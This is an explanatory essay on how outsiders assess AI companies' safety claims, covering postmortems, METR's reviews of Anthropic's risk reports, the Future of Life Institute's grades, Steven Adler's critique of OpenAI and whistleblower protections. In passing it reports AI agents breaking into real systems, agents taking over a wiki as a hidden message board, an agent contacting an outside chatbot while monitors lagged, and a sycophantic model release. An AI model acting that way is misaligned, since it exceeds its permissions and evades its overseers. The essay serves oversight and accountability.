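Most of the evidence about the 2026 break-ins came from the companies whose models caused them, and most evidence about product safety work in general also comes from the companies doing it. Outside evaluators, graders and former employees can partly correct this record, but none of them sees everything the company knows.

### Why more postmortems can mean fewer failures

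Outsiders see a postmortem only if something fails, somebody notices and the company decides to explain it. Suppose one company has 10 serious failures in a year, notices 8 and explains 6, while another has 40, notices 12 and explains 3. The second company has four times as many failures but publishes half as many postmortems, so it would look safer to anyone who judged safety by counting postmortems.

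Failures have stayed hidden from outsiders because the company missed them or, it seems, did not disclose them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company missed the Claude Opus 4.6 break-in until it gathered transcripts for METR. Preparing for this outside review therefore helped uncover the failure. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before it became public.

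Companies sometimes disclose failures that outsiders had almost no chance of finding. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed that its classifiers against biological weapons had been off for 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026 (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A company that cared only about its image would have left this out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for disclosures it didn't have to make, presuming that it hasn't left out the worst. That presumption seems fair, but outsiders can't test it.

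A company's first explanation can also be wrong. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later walked this back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

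Anthropic disclosed the classifier gap in a report on catastrophic risk that covers the period to 15 July 2026. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxes would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the scenarios it considers.

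METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment risk in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they attributed that level mainly to its models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

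METR supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, but gave little support to the idea that its safeguards were working. If a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk stays low even when the monitoring is poor. That reassurance may not hold for the next model.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is unusually direct evidence that a company's published record can look better than its private one. But it concerns only one report, and readers can't tell how large the difference is because the examples are still secret.

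In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the claim but rejected much of the company's argument for it. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey, in which the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

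In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low in July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's access and Anthropic's control over the text varied from one project to the next.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
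|---|---|---|
| September: test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit it |
| October: misalignment review | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| November: speed of AI research | Extensive non-public data | Could redact it, and did |

METR (2026) did the September test under an unpaid agreement. The most important change came on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. According to a Japanese report, Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and it has no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

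Giving METR better access doesn't necessarily let the public see more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and say which ones depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence, and unless METR is independent, this is no better than having to trust Anthropic's.

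*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

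The last point is the strongest. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. The complaint about social ties is reasonable too, although METR has since publicly criticised Anthropic's methods, monitoring and judgement of its own threshold, which a group that mostly wanted to please the company could easily have avoided.

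Other companies have also given METR access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. But METR's work mostly concerns catastrophic risk, and no outside group has comparable access to check how often strangers hijack email assistants or how many spammers keep their accounts. To find out, researchers usually have to attack the released product themselves, as Aonan Guan did with the GitHub agents.

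### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies and more subjects, but with much less access. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, graded each company in each area. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

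| | Overall | Current harms | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | F | F | D |

"Current harms" is the closest of these to product safety, and companies rank differently on it than they do overall. Meta came fourth overall but did worse on current harms than Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, another Chinese company. Even this grade is a rough guide to the work of product safety teams, because it combines safety benchmarks, user privacy, watermarking, incident response and military contracts. None of the 37 indicators is specifically about prompt injection, catching spammers or how quickly a company fixes flaws.

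The panel's advice about authority is more directly useful. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. The panel couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives. It also found that xAI has no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision. These findings fit what the companies' own frameworks include and omit.

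A company can raise its overall grade just by publishing more. Suppose two companies are equally safe and both score 2.0, a C, in five of the areas. One gets a B+ for information sharing and the other a D, worth 3.3 and 1.0. If all six areas count equally, which roughly fits the published scores, the averages are

(5 × 2.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 ≈ 2.2 and (5 × 2.0 + 1.0) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.8.

The more open company gets a C and the other a C-. The real effect is probably larger, because openness also affects the other areas. If a company carefully tests whether its model helps people make weapons but tells nobody, the panel can't give it credit in "risk assessment". Some indicators are only loosely related to safety, such as whether the company took part in the institute's survey or endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

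Openness is still worth rewarding, because outsiders can find mistakes only in what they can read. But people are wrong to treat the grade as a measure of how safe the products are. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. By then, Claude had broken into a real system and Anthropic's classifiers had missed eleven months of contractor chats, but the company didn't disclose either incident until later that summer, so its grade, the highest of the nine, couldn't reflect them.

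### Steven Adler's challenge to OpenAI

Former employees can describe decisions that never appear in a system card. Steven Adler led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021 and left the company in late 2024. In an essay for The New York Times, reprinted in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he explains why OpenAI once banned erotic uses of its models. His team found that a prominent customer's role-playing game was producing sexual stories, some involving children. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as explicitly lewd. OpenAI imposed the ban after months of debate, mostly because users were forming intense emotional attachments to chatbots and the company lacked tools to manage the risk.

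Adler is a good witness to that decision, although he has some interest in presenting his own team's work well. Fortune (2025) confirms that he left OpenAI before it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025, so he couldn't have seen the debate about launching it from the inside. Other researchers can check some of his criticism without inside knowledge, such as his claim that a test for sycophancy can cost less than $10 in computing power.

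Adler's main demand is for evidence. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health problems and would allow erotica for adults. Adler asked the company to prove that it had mitigated the problems. He wanted regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish similar reports on other safety problems.

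OpenAI published its 0.07% estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania that month, but Adler objected that it gave no earlier figures for comparison. The share could have fallen from 0.2% or risen from 0.03%, so readers can't tell whether the product was getting safer. OpenAI's reported drop in unsatisfactory answers to people in distress suggests that ChatGPT improved by the company's own standards, but it doesn't show whether fewer users were in trouble. Quarterly figures collected in the same way would be much more informative.

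### Who protects whistleblowers and outside testers?

Current employees know more than Adler about recent launches, but they also have more to lose by speaking. California's SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from punishing employees who raise concerns, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. To be protected, employees need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's AI rules, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

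Those conditions exclude most of product safety teams' disputes, because few involve the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the law counts as catastrophic. The OpenAI employees who wanted to warn Canadian police about the future Tumbler Ridge shooter probably wouldn't have qualified for protection, and neither would a tester who thought a new model was too flattering. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and releasing a flawed model is often legal.

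Europe's protection is broader in one respect. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff. But it protects someone who goes straight to the press only in limited circumstances.

A whistleblowing policy may also do little if people expect to be punished for speaking up. The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of Meta's policy reasonably well, but its reviewers thought the company undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

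Outside testers mostly depend on promises from the companies they test, such as Anthropic's promise not to sue researchers who follow its bounty rules. In 2022, the US Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. It also concerns security flaws, so it is a poor fit for someone who pretends to be suicidal to test a chatbot's answers. METR has negotiated better terms, but independent researchers usually can't do the same.

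### The records that would show a team's authority

Three kinds of record would help outsiders judge whether a safety team can stop or delay a product. No large AI company appears to publish any of them regularly. Most publicly known cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Record | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Launches refused or delayed over safety | Whether a warning can hold back a product | Single cases, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra |
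| Objections that leaders overruled | How often the company ships against its staff's advice | OpenAI's admission that it launched the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts |
| Time from first warning to action | Whether staff can act on what they find | Dates for some incidents at both companies |

A count of refusals would be easy to misread on its own, partly because a product manager who expects a refusal may withdraw the launch first. The company would also need to publish how many objections staff raised and whether, after each one, it fixed the problem, delayed the launch, withdrew it or went ahead anyway.

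A company's response time depends heavily on which alert it counts from. OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym tests on the day of the 19 July alert, which was 22 days after the alert of 27 June. A company should count from the first alert, even if staff misunderstood it, because misunderstanding alerts is one of the failures the record should show.

OpenAI has published at least one incident report detailed enough for outsiders to see how quickly it responded. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to the company's account of an agent that found a way to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The delay therefore came after detection, while somebody decided what to do or tried to find out who could stop the run.

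Companies may not want to publish every internal argument, and doing so might make staff speak less freely. Embedded evaluators could instead count the objections and refusals. Amodei has pledged that such evaluators will check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, and METR's six staff may already have enough access to begin. Anthropic redacted METR's November report to avoid helping its competitors, but publishing how often its leaders overruled a safety objection wouldn't help a competitor build anything.
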